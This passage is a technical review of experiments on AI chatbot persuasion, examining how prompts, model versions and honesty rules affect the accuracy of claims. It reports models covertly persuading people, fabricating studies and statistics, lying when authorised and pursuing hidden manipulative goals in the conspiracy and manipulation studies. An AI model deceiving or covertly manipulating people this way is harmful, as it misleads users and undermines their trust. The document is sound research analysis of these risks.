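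### What the eight prompts ask for

All eight prompts begin with the same instruction to persuade without revealing that aim, and then differ. The last column of the table shows each prompt's average effect on attitudes across all studies, relative to the basic prompt.

| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Claims per conversation, Study 3 | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with data and research findings that the listener is unlikely to know; cite specific studies | 21.8 | +2.3 |
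| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate, with devices such as cost-benefit analysis and comparisons between countries | 12.8 | +1.3 |
| Mega | Mix and match the six named strategies | 12.4 | +1.4 |
| Norms | Show that people like the listener, and respected figures, agree | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell a short, emotional story about somebody's experience | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 4.3 | – |
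| Deep canvassing | Ask open questions and reflect the answers back before offering any arguments | 2.4 | −1.5 |
| Moral reframing | Find out what the listener values and present the policy in those terms | 2.1 | −0.8 |

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the information prompt as a focus on high-quality facts, but its instructions are to use "compelling" evidence that is new to the listener and to present it "authoritatively". The prompt contains no instruction to be accurate and doesn't specify how many facts to use.

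To check that the models followed their instructions, the researchers had GPT-4o grade 1,000 randomly chosen conversations for the presence of each strategy. Under every prompt, the assigned strategy got the highest average grade. No human graded the same conversations, and the researchers advise readers not to rely on the exact figures.

In Study 3, the software randomly assigned each prompt to one in eight conversations, regardless of the model or issue. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between prompts in any of the studies. Any difference in a model's accuracy score between prompts is therefore almost certainly due to the prompt.

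The information prompt asks for facts, preferably unfamiliar ones, and for named studies, and it discourages emotional appeals. Any of these instructions could lower accuracy. The experiment did not vary them separately, so random assignment can only establish the effect of the prompt as a whole.

### The size of the drop

The researchers compare the information prompt with the other seven combined. The table shows the average share of accurate claims per conversation for the commercial models in this comparison. In each row, about half of the conversations used the models as their developers released them, and the other half added the step that selects the most persuasive of several candidate replies.

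| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt | Difference (points) | Inaccurate share multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (Study 2) | 82.0% | 73.3% | −8.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 2) | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (Study 3) | 89.5% | 84.4% | −5.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | 82.0% | 72.2% | −9.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 (Study 3) | 78.3% | 62.1% | −16.2 | 1.7 |
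| Grok 3 (Study 3) | 73.2% | 44.9% | −28.4 | 2.1 |

Every model scored lower under the information prompt, and none of the drops is plausibly due to chance. Grok 3, made by xAI, had the largest drop. More than half of its claims under this prompt were inaccurate, according to the verifier.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the prompt affected some models' accuracy more than others'. Their interaction test compares the drops in accuracy for two models. Accuracy fell by 16.2 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 5.1 points for the August 2024 version, an interaction of −11.1 points (95% confidence interval −13.3 to −8.8). For GPT-4.5 in Study 3, again compared with the August 2024 GPT-4o, the interaction was −4.7 points (−6.9 to −2.6). For Grok 3, it was −23.2 points.

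The result for GPT-4.5 in Study 2 is weaker than the paper suggests. The methods section gives *p* < .001 for the interactions on accuracy, but the supplement gives *p* = .032 for the GPT-4.5 interaction, and *p* = .057 when the outcome is the average veracity score.

The GPT-4.5 interactions also depend on measuring the drop in accuracy in percentage points. In both studies, the information prompt multiplied the share of inaccurate claims by about 1.5 for both GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell by more points because a larger share of its claims were inaccurate to begin with. Only the March 2025 GPT-4o and Grok 3 stand out by this ratio, so the point differences are not evidence that GPT-4.5 is unusually sensitive to the prompt.

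Some prompts in the comparison group also ask for facts. The mega prompt includes almost all of the information prompt's text as one of its options, and the norms prompt asks for statistics on local support where possible. So the drop in accuracy relative to the basic prompt alone could be larger or smaller than the figures in the table.

### Conversations without claims

The accuracy analysis in Study 3 left out conversations without claims. Judging by the degrees of freedom of the published regressions, this excluded 7 of about 2,200 conversations under the information prompt and about 4,100 of 15,700 (26%) under the other prompts. The same figures suggest that, under the other prompts, roughly 42% of conversations with the August 2024 GPT-4o had no claims, compared with 25% for GPT-4.5, 17% for the March 2025 GPT-4o and 13% for Grok 3.

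Could these exclusions produce the whole drop? Suppose each model was exactly as accurate with any given participant under the information prompt as under the others. The score under the information prompt would then be an average over everyone, including the kind of person whose conversation would have had no claims under another prompt. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, those people would have to make up the difference between 78% for the other 83% of participants and 62% overall:

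(62.1% − 0.83 × 78.3%) / 0.17 = −17%

The exclusions can't explain this drop by themselves, because the missing group would need a negative accuracy, which is impossible. The same is true for Grok 3. For GPT-4.5, the missing group would need an accuracy of about 43%, which is possible but hard to believe when the claims everyone else heard were 82% accurate.

For the August 2024 GPT-4o, the missing group would need an accuracy of only about 78% to explain the 5-point drop. That is quite plausible, so the drop may reflect which conversations the analysis included. The evidence that asking for facts makes a model less accurate comes mainly from the other three models.

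### How accurate the extra claims were

A lower percentage doesn't mean that listeners heard fewer true things. If a model makes *n*₀ claims per conversation under the other prompts, of which a share *p*₀ is accurate, and *n*₁ claims under the information prompt, of which a share *p*₁ is accurate, then

accuracy of the added claims = (*n*₁*p*₁ − *n*₀*p*₀) / (*n*₁ − *n*₀)

The March 2025 GPT-4o made 9.4 claims per conversation under the other prompts, of which about 7.4 (78.3%) were accurate. Under the information prompt, it made 27.8 claims, of which about 17.3 were accurate. About 9.9 (54%) of the 18.4 additional claims were accurate. The information prompt therefore produced more than twice as many accurate claims and about five times as many inaccurate ones.

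| Model (Study 3) | Accurate claims, other → information | Inaccurate claims, other → information | Claims added | Accuracy of added claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.6 → 9.2 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 7.9 | 83% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.8 → 16.1 | 1.5 → 6.2 | 14.0 | 66% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 7.4 → 17.3 | 2.0 → 10.5 | 18.4 | 54% |
| Grok 3 | 9.5 → 15.8 | 3.5 → 19.4 | 22.2 | 28% |

These results are approximate because the formula requires pooled shares, and the published conversation averages may be somewhat higher. If the true figure for the March 2025 GPT-4o under the information prompt were 5 points lower, with no change for the other prompts, the accuracy of the added claims would be 46% instead of 54%. The data therefore only support an estimate of "about half".

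The extra claims are also "added" only in the sense that the total is higher. Nobody had the same conversation under both prompts, and the information prompt probably replaces many claims as well as adding new ones, so the model may not have made any of the original nine claims under that prompt.

### Why the share might fall

The simplest explanation is that the model runs out of well-known facts. On any issue, some figures appear in thousands of articles and many more appear in only a few. If a model uses the best-known figures first, its ninth claim is more likely to be accurate than its twenty-fifth. The table above fits this idea, since the models that added the most claims also had the least accurate additions. But the table covers only four models, and a model that often invents facts would also add many claims and get many of them wrong.

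The number of claims can't be the only influence on accuracy. Under the information prompt, the August 2024 GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation, and 84% were accurate. Under the other prompts, the March 2025 version made 9.4, and 78% were accurate. The newer version was less accurate even though it made slightly fewer claims and wasn't told to look for unfamiliar facts.

Comparing the accuracy of earlier and later claims would be a better test. If the March 2025 GPT-4o runs out of facts, its first nine claims under the information prompt should be about 78% accurate, and later claims should be less accurate. If it uses obscure material from the start because of the prompt's instructions, the first nine should already be well below 78%. The conversation logs aren't public for privacy reasons, so Hackenburg and colleagues would have to run this test themselves or share the data under restrictions.

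A second explanation is that the model invents specific details because the prompt instructs it to cite specific studies but supplies none. A model arguing for net zero might correctly state that insulation lowers heating bills, but then add a made-up university, year and saving of 23%, which makes the claim as written false.

Claims with more details can be less accurate even if the model is just as accurate on each detail. Suppose it gets each detail right 90% of the time, independently of the others. A claim with one detail is then accurate 90% of the time, and a claim with four details only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Claim extraction would keep most of these details, so the verifier would receive them.

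To test this explanation, researchers could sort claims into specific ones, which contain a number or a named source, and general ones, then compare accuracy between prompts within each type. Suppose 60% of specific claims and 90% of general claims are accurate whichever prompt is used. If 40% of the claims under the other prompts are specific, overall accuracy is 78%. For accuracy to fall to 62% under the information prompt, about 93% of the claims would have to be specific. If the actual share were 70%, the increase in specific claims would explain only about half of the drop. Fact-checkers could also delete the figure from each inaccurate claim and rate what remains.

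The third possibility is that the claims are as true as before but harder to verify. If the verifier never accepted a false claim, it would have to miss an additional 21% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's true claims for the score to fall from 78% to 62%, and an additional 39% of Grok 3's true claims to explain that model's drop. Missing an additional 21% is conceivable when the prompt asks for little-known research, but 39% is unlikely.

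The average veracity scores suggest that the verifier found many of the inaccurate claims to be wrong, rather than being unable to settle them. A claim it can't settle should score near 50, and one it finds to be wrong should score near 0. Under the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o averaged 58.6, with 62% of its claims scoring above 50 and so counting as accurate. If the other 38% had all scored exactly 50, the accurate claims would have averaged only 64, which would be strangely low given that the verifier scored 70% of the claims in the transparency study at 90 or more. The inaccurate claims would have averaged about 7 if the accurate ones averaged 90, and about 23 if the accurate ones averaged 80.

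The verifier seems to have firmly rejected most of the claims that it counted as inaccurate, so the drop is unlikely to consist mainly of uncertain scores at the midpoint. But a verifier might also give a 0 to a claim about a real study that it failed to find. The written justifications should show whether it rejected a claim because it found contrary evidence ("the official figure is 14%") or because "no such study could be found". For claims rejected on the second ground, somebody would have to search library databases and, if necessary, write to the supposed authors. That would turn up at least some of the real studies and none of the invented ones.

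The same prompt could also be split into versions that ask for either many familiar facts or a few unfamiliar ones, each with or without a demand for named studies. If accuracy fell only when the prompt demanded named studies, the better explanation would be that the model was inventing claims or that its claims were hard to verify. If accuracy fell whenever the model had to make many claims, the better explanation would be that it was running out of facts.

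### The same prompt with a newer model

All the models in the core study date from May 2025 or earlier. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* used the information prompt word for word with gpt-5.6-terra, and the verifier rated 95.7% of the model's claims accurate.

The experiment ran from 26 to 31 July 2026, with 1,500 adults in the UK. Each discussed one of 60 policy statements from the core study with a chatbot for two to six rounds. One group saw no notice. A second saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third saw the same label, a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and the main text of those instructions. Support for the assigned policy rose by 12.6 points in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. The chatbot's server never received the participant's group, so the model could adjust its claims to the notice only in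 response to what people wrote.

Every participant talked with a chatbot that had the information prompt, so the study has no direct measure of how much the prompt lowered accuracy. But accuracy averaged 96.2% across conversations, and no other prompt could have scored above 100%, so the measured drop for gpt-5.6-terra in this setting can't have been more than 3.8 points. The smallest drop in the core study was 5.1 points. The prompt may still have had as large an effect in relative terms, since a rise in the inaccurate share from 1.9% to 3.8% would be a doubling, about the same as for Grok 3.

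The newer model was probably tested in an easier setting. Its conversations could last only six rounds instead of ten, and it made about 8.5 claims per conversation, fewer than any model in Study 3 under the same prompt. A model that makes so few claims may never get to the obscure ones. But the August 2024 GPT-4o made only slightly more claims and scored 84% in Study 3, so a low count is unlikely to fully explain the newer model's high score.

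The choice of issues may also have helped. The researchers took four statements from each of 15 policy areas, favouring those that had produced large attitude changes in the core study (10.1 to 21.3 points). If models persuade by presenting facts, these issues may have an unusual number of good facts available.

The researchers also had to soften the wording of one statement. In trial runs, gpt-5.6-terra refused five out of ten times to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". With the milder wording, it complied all ten times. A model that refuses to argue for a position that is hard to defend makes no false claims in support of it, so refusals can raise the model's accuracy score without any improvement in its knowledge.

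An experiment that randomly gave gpt-5.6-terra either the information prompt or the basic prompt, on the same issues, would directly measure any drop in accuracy. A version that asks for 25 claims per conversation would also be useful. If accuracy stayed near 96%, the newer model would have largely avoided the drop seen in GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 GPT-4o. If it fell towards 80%, the high score in July 2026 would be due in large part to the model making so few claims.

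## How accuracy changes when the prompt assigns a side or sets a rule about truth

The side researchers assign a model, and any rule they give it about honesty, can change its accuracy a great deal. In one American experiment, a chatbot's first message scored about 88 out of 100 for accuracy when it supported Kamala Harris and about 53 when it supported Donald Trump.

### Chatbots that support a candidate

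That experiment was one of three that Lin and colleagues ran before national elections. According to Waldron, more than 2,300 people took part in the US in 2024, 1,530 in Canada in 2025 and 2,118 in Poland in 2025. Each participant talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to support one of the two main candidates. In the US, the chatbot was also randomly assigned to focus on either policy or the candidates' personal qualities.

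The chatbots apparently had instructions to be honest. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that inaccuracies spread unevenly "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

A search model from Perplexity gave each of the chatbot's messages a single overall score from 0 to 100, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a message contained a false claim. In one published example, a message defending Trump's trustworthiness scored 90. The explanation for the score listed no false statements but included a request for more detail on his legal troubles and economic record.

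The table shows the average scores that the published regressions imply. The American figures assume that the two groups were the same size.

| Experiment | Left-leaning candidate | Right-leaning candidate |
|---|---|---|
| US, first message | 88.0 (Harris) | 53.4 (Trump) |
| US, fourth message | 91.7 (Harris) | 83.1 (Trump) |
| Canada, ordinary instructions | 81.8 (Carney) | 79.5 (Poilievre) |
| Canada, told to avoid facts | 79.5 (Carney) | 72.3 (Poilievre) |
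| Poland, ordinary instructions | 81.7 (Trzaskowski) | 75.4 (Nawrocki) |

Over whole conversations, the American gap was 22.5 points. It shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth, mainly because the pro-Trump messages became more accurate. Perhaps the chatbot made its boldest claims at the start and then mostly answered questions, so later messages contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Because the gap depends on how long people talk, a study that used single messages would have found a much larger one with the same chatbot.

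Assigning opposite sides doesn't always produce a gap in accuracy. Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot that argued for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Its median score was 90, and the 1-point difference between the two sides was not statistically significant.

The Canadian results also complicate the finding that asking for facts lowers accuracy. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its average score fell by 4.7 points instead of rising. In Poland, the same instruction had no clear effect. Without facts, a chatbot may make sweeping statements about a candidate's record, and a verifier that scores whole messages can give lower scores for those. Most such statements would never have reached the core study's verifier, because its extractor looked only for checkable claims.

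### Checking the verifier for political bias

A verifier biased toward left-leaning sources could produce the same pattern, so Lin and colleagues tested their verifier in two ways. They first compared Perplexity's Sonar Pro model with three professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for checking. The model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, higher than the 0.62 correlation among the professionals' own ratings. On the 114 articles where all three professionals chose the same category, the model almost always scored true articles above the rest.

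This is good evidence that the model can judge news articles, but the experiment involved chatbot messages. The American messages were also scored by a different Perplexity model, Sonar Huge. And a high correlation across all articles doesn't rule out errors that favour one party.

For the second check, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of the American messages, with the verifier's evaluations, to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. About 20 people rated their agreement with each evaluation on a six-point scale. All 80 evaluations had average ratings above the midpoint of 3.5, and the overall average was 4.37.

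That result is reassuring, but people saw the verdict before they judged it, and a confident explanation can persuade someone who knows little about the subject. The overall average of 4.37 could also come from a partisan split, such as 5.2 among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. A stronger test would have people score the messages without seeing the verdict and would report the two parties' scores separately.

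Lin and colleagues also tested whether the gap was specific to their chatbot, which combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model. They gave 12 other models the opening texts of 400 participants and scored each model's first reply. Pro-Trump replies scored about 49 points lower on average. The gap evidently isn't limited to one system, but the same verifier scored all the replies, and a biased verifier would also have produced a gap for every model.

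A slant in the verifier is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, because the verifier's ratings closely matched those of professionals. A slant could more easily explain the 2-point gap in Canada, or much of the 6-point gap in Poland.

### Why one side might score lower

Because participants got their candidate at random, the choice of candidate caused the difference in scores, but it is harder to say why. Gordon Pennycook, a senior author of the study, told Waldron that the result mirrors a common finding that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information than those on the left. Models that learned from such text may have more false claims to draw on when they argue for the right. Vargiu and Nai similarly point to "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

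But the three experiments involved only six politicians, so the effect of party can't be separated from the effect of the individual. The gap in the American experiment may have more to do with Trump than with the right in general. Testing dozens of candidates from each party, perhaps for seats in a legislature, would show how much of the gap remains.

The gap can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models are equally accurate when they support the same candidate, and both score 22.5 points lower when supporting Trump than when supporting Harris. If one supports Trump in 60% of its conversations and the other in 40%, the first will score 4.5 points lower overall. Random assignment usually prevents this within a single experiment, but the mix of positions may differ considerably between studies.

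### Arguing for a true or a false answer

Jones and colleagues used questions that, unlike a choice between election candidates, have correct answers, so they could tell the model to defend either a truth or a falsehood. In the prompt, they authorised the model to lie, told it that the correctness of its answer was unimportant, and forbade it to change sides. They used GPT-4.5 in their first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

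Another model, GPT-5.5, then checked each transcript for various features. It found false statements in 51% of the models' conversations and misleading ones in 37%. These figures cover about 2,950 conversations with nearly 600 people across all four experiments, whether or not those people learned the correct answer after each conversation. They exclude the 614 conversations in the fourth experiment in which a human did the persuading.

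Both figures also combine two very different kinds of conversation:

| Answer the model had to defend | Conversations with a false statement | Conversations with a misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| True | 7% | 5% |
| False | 94% | 68% |
| Both combined | 51% | 37% |

The combined figures are close to the midpoint because the models defended a false answer in about half of the conversations. If they had done so in only a tenth, about 16% of conversations would have contained a false statement (0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 94%). So the 51% results mostly from the design and doesn't indicate how often these models make false statements.

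The share of conversations containing at least one false statement also can't be compared with the 19% of claims that were inaccurate in the core study. If a model made ten claims per conversation and each had an independent 5% chance of being false, about 40% of its conversations would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A model that defends a wrong answer will usually state that answer, so the 94% is not surprising. The 7% is more informative, because models defending the truth had no need to say anything false. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 made a false statement in 23 (4.8%) of the conversations where it defended the truth. Eleven of those 23 were about whether a billiard ball is smoother than an Earth shrunk to the same size. GPT-5 repeatedly got the scale wrong, for example by giving Mount Everest a scaled height of about 0.15 mm instead of 0.04 mm. Human persuaders who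 defended the truth made false statements in 35% of their conversations.

The figure for misleading statements is less reliable. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, their Cohen's kappa for this feature was only 0.36, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The label also adds little to the one for false statements, since only 51 of all 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, contained a misleading statement but no false one.

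### Telling a model to use only accurate information

Costello and colleagues tested a rule about truth in their experiments on conspiracy theories. In Studies 1 and 2, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, they removed that permission and told the model to always use "accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for both accuracy and persuasion. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, while Studies 2 and 3 used the standard version.

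Their accuracy scores cover only claims that support the model's assigned side. A claim counts as false if it scores below 40, a lower cutoff than in the core study.

| Study | Side | Average score | False claims | Model argued its side | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no safeguards, may invent evidence (1,092 people) | For the theory | 65.0 | 26.5% | 97% | +13.6 |
| | Against | 77.2 | 11.8% | 98% | −12.1 |
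| 2: standard model, may invent evidence (814 people) | For the theory | 67.5 | 22.8% | 97% | +11.9 |
| | Against | 87.0 | 4.5% | 99% | −12.9 |
| 3: standard model, must be accurate (818 people) | For the theory | 85.6 | 5.9% | 85% | +4.6 |
| | Against | 89.9 | 4.0% | 99.5% | −11.0 |

Between Studies 2 and 3, the average score rose by 18 points when the model argued for the theory but by only 3 when it argued against. The model was the same and had no new information, so many of its false claims in Study 2 can't have come from a lack of information. It could evidently identify, at least roughly, which claims to leave out. The new prompt also made the model much less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, but barely less persuasive when it argued against them.

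The comparison is limited because Costello and colleagues recruited the two samples separately instead of randomly assigning people to one prompt or the other. Participants' average age was 59 in Study 2 and 48 in Study 3. This difference is unlikely to have changed the model's accuracy much, but it could have affected how much people's beliefs changed.

The researchers also changed two things in the prompt at once, the permission to invent evidence and the rule about truth. None of their studies left out both, so we don't know how accurate GPT-4o would have been with neither instruction. If it would have scored about 85 anyway, most of the difference between the studies came from the permission, and the rule added little. Randomly assigning people to a prompt with the permission, the rule or neither would show how much each instruction affects accuracy.

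### When models don't follow the instruction

A model given a rule about truth, or permission to break it, may follow the instruction, ignore it, refuse the task or make mistakes. A difference in accuracy between two prompts reflects all of these behaviors combined. To interpret it, researchers have to measure how often the model did what it was told.

In Study 3, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model had often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. People's belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. If *x* is the average change in the other conversations, then

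4.55 = 0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4)

which gives an *x* of about 7.8 points. Belief had risen by 11.9 points in Study 2. Of the 7.3-point drop between the studies, about 4 points therefore came from weaker persuasion when the model did argue its side, and about 3 from conversations in which it didn't. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the model's failure to comply, but on these figures that accounts for somewhat less than half.

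A model's failure to argue for its assigned side can also distort its accuracy score. Suppose that 80% of a model's claims are accurate when it promotes a theory and 95% are accurate when it argues against it. If the model is told to promote the theory but argues against it in 15% of conversations, and makes the same number of claims in each conversation, it will score about 82% overall. The extra 2 points come from claims that oppose the side it was told to defend. Costello and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the claims that support the assigned side.

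Dropping the conversations in which the model didn't comply creates another problem. A model may agree to defend the more plausible theories but refuse to defend the absurd ones, so the remaining conversations would be about easier subjects. Costello and colleagues therefore also worked out whether the model would have complied if assigned the opposite side, and compared conversations in which it would have argued either side. In Study 3, promoting a theory still moved belief about 3 points less than arguing against it.

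In Study 4, 1,272 people talked with one of four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

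With the same permission to lie, the share of false claims ranged from 4% to 89% across models. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. Claude almost always argued for the theory but made false claims about half as often as Grok or Gemini, so a model can argue the side it is given without lying as much as the prompt allows. Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 during the study, so the Gemini row mixes two models. Similarly, in the core study, permission to make up evidence barely changed the accuracy score of Llama 3.1 405B.

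Compliance with the prompt is hard to measure. Costello and colleagues used an automated evaluator to judge whether the model tried to persuade in its first substantive message, and the evaluator agreed with human coders 84% of the time. But a model can follow its instructions at first and abandon them later, as some did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Only about a fifth of those reversals appeared in the first message, so checking only first messages would have missed most of them.

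The reversals were also unevenly spread. Models abandoned a false answer in 8% of conversations but a true one in only 1 of 1,467. The overall reversal rate rose from 0.8% in a participant's first conversation to 9% in the fifth. The researchers suggest this may be because models follow instructions less well as the text they have to process gets longer. One question, about when a sourdough starter that doubles every day would half fill its jar, accounted for nearly half of all reversals. To find out whether a prompt was followed, researchers should therefore check whole conversations and report results by topic.

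Even a search for reversals misses some conversations in which the model never really argues for its assigned answer. When Jones and colleagues looked for these conversations separately, they found that only 30% had been labeled as reversals.

### Manipulation is not the same as inaccuracy

Some studies compare honest and dishonest persuasion without checking individual claims. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model discussed public policy, finance or health with them, with a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one version of the prompt, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they left out the techniques and instructed it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. A control group read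 information cards.

The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and how far people's beliefs and behaviour changed. More frequent manipulation wasn't consistently associated with more success. A count of manipulative techniques can't replace a count of false claims, because a model can frighten someone about their pension with correct figures or calmly quote an invented rate of return.

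The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the rule about truth, because the two prompts also differ in whether they ask for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues could better isolate it by keeping the hidden goal, leaving out the manipulative techniques, and randomly including or omitting the rule. They would then need to fact-check the claims in both sets of conversations.

Akbulut and colleagues also cite Schoenegger and colleagues, who found language models more persuasive than people who had an incentive to persuade. That experiment covered both truthful and deceptive persuasion, but the finding concerns what participants came to believe. A model assigned to deceive people may still make mostly true claims while arguing for a false conclusion, and only checking those claims would show whether it did.

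## Whether inaccurate claims add to persuasion

A model can change people's minds while saying false things, even if the falsehoods are not what changed them. The core study's results have led people to mix up three statements:

- Conditions that persuade more tend to have less accurate claims.
- Inaccurate claims persuade people more than accurate claims would have.
- Making many claims both persuades people and lowers accuracy, so the inaccuracy is a by-product.

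A correlation between persuasion and inaccuracy doesn't show whether people were persuaded by falsehoods or by the sheer volume of claims, because both would produce it. Forcing a chatbot to be accurate would make it less persuasive if the falsehoods were responsible, but it could stay just as persuasive if the volume was.

### Persuasive conditions are often less accurate, but not always

The table shows how several differences between models in the core study affected persuasion, the number of claims and accuracy. A dash means unknown.

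| Comparison | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | about +8 | −12.5 |
| Llama models, selecting the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | +1.2 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | – | +4.9 |
| Ten times the computing power, with the same later training | +1.8 | – | +5.0 |
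| Grok 3 instead of GPT-4.5 (Study 3) | −1.5 | about +6 | −12.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise a pattern in which persuasion rises and accuracy falls. The change of GPT-4o version and the selection of replies both fit this pattern. But among open models of different sizes given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Grok 3 made more claims than GPT-4.5 and got more of them wrong, yet it persuaded people less.

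### How much the number of claims explains

To relate information density to persuasion, the researchers calculated the average number of claims and the average final attitude for each of the eight prompts in each of four rounds of conversations. Across these 32 pairs of averages, the correlation was 0.77, with a very wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99. The slope was estimated more precisely, at 0.30 attitude points per claim (0.23 to 0.38).

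The differences in claims may not have caused the differences in attitudes. The prompts caused both, and a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a message's length, tone and structure.

A second analysis covered models and training methods as well as prompts. The researchers predicted the number of claims in each condition, then tested how well that prediction explained attitudes. The prediction accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, also emphasizes information density in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

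If each claim really added the 0.30 points implied by the slope, the newer GPT-4o's eight extra claims would account for about 2.4 points of its 3.5-point advantage. But selecting the most persuasive reply added only 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations, which would account for 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The selected replies must have been more persuasive for some reason other than the number of claims.

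### The experiment with fabricated information

Study 2 included the most direct test of whether falsehoods persuade. Some participants talked with Llama 3.1 405B under the ordinary information prompt, and others talked with the same model under that prompt plus an instruction to use fabricated information.

The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points (95% interval 0.72 to 4.29). Persuasion changed by −0.73 points (−1.74 to 0.28, *p* = 0.157). Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product.

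It is weak evidence, because the two groups heard nearly the same mixture of true and false claims. If the model made ten claims per conversation, an increase of 2.5 percentage points is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. With about 3,600 participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in persuasion of about 1.4 points. To produce a difference that large, each extra false claim would have had to move attitudes by almost 6 points more than the accurate claim it replaced, which is about 19 times the 0.30 points associated with an ordinary claim.

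The March 2025 GPT-4o had a larger drop in accuracy under the information prompt, 16.2 points. If the effect on persuasion grows in proportion to the drop in accuracy, the upper end of the interval becomes 0.28 × 16.2 / 2.51, or 1.8 points of extra persuasion. The information prompt was 2.3 points more persuasive than the basic prompt, so the experiment can't rule out that falsehoods accounted for most of that difference.

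The test would be stronger if inaccurate claims had increased by much more than the verifier detected. If the true increase was 10 points, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.5 points instead of 1.8. Reading a few hundred of the conversations would help to establish how large the increase was.

### Holding the number of claims constant

Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a regression across all the conditions in each round:

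attitude change = *a* + *b* × total claims + *c* × inaccurate claims

An additional accurate claim raises only the total number of claims, so it is associated with a change of *b* in persuasion. An additional inaccurate claim raises both the total and the number of inaccurate claims, so it is associated with a change of *b* + *c*. The coefficient *c* is therefore the change for an inaccurate claim minus the change for an accurate one.

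| Round | Points per accurate claim (*b*) | Points per inaccurate claim (*b* + *c*) | Difference *c* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, first round | 1.21 | −2.24 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Study 1, second round | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Study 2 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Study 3 | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

No round produced a significant positive difference, and two produced significant negative ones. Taken literally, an inaccurate claim in Study 3 added almost nothing to persuasion. But the experiments did not randomize the number of inaccurate claims, and other factors could also produce a negative coefficient.

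Many persuaders in the first round of Study 1 were small models. A model with half a billion parameters gets facts wrong and also writes poor arguments, so the large negative coefficient probably reflects these models' general weakness. The second round avoided that problem by using only GPT-4o, but its interval is so wide that it excludes very little.

Diminishing returns could also produce a negative coefficient. Suppose accuracy has no effect at all, and every doubling of the number of claims adds 2 points of persuasion:

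| Claims | Inaccurate claims | Attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 |

The regression fits these three conditions perfectly with *b* = 1 and *c* = −2. It assumes that every claim adds the same amount, so if the twentieth claim adds less than the fifth, it attributes the difference to the inaccurate claims. The same error could easily have occurred in Study 3, because the conditions with the most claims were often the least accurate.

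Misrated claims distort the coefficient too. If the verifier's error rates are the same in every condition, *c* keeps its sign but comes out too large, because the estimate equals the true value divided by Youden's *J*. Errors that vary between conditions can change the sign. For example, suppose conversations in two conditions each contain 20 claims, 4 of them false. One condition uses little-known research, and the verifier wrongly rejects 4 of its true claims, so it appears to have 8 inaccurate claims. If people find the little-known facts more convincing and move 2 points further, the regression will show a gain of 0.5 points per extra "inaccurate" claim, even though both conditions had the same number of false claims.

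The opposite mistake may be more common. An invented statistic that sounds plausible is likely to convince the listener and might also get past the verifier. The regression then counts it as accurate, which makes *c* too low. So the regression doesn't support the idea that falsehoods persuade better than truths, but it can't rule it out.

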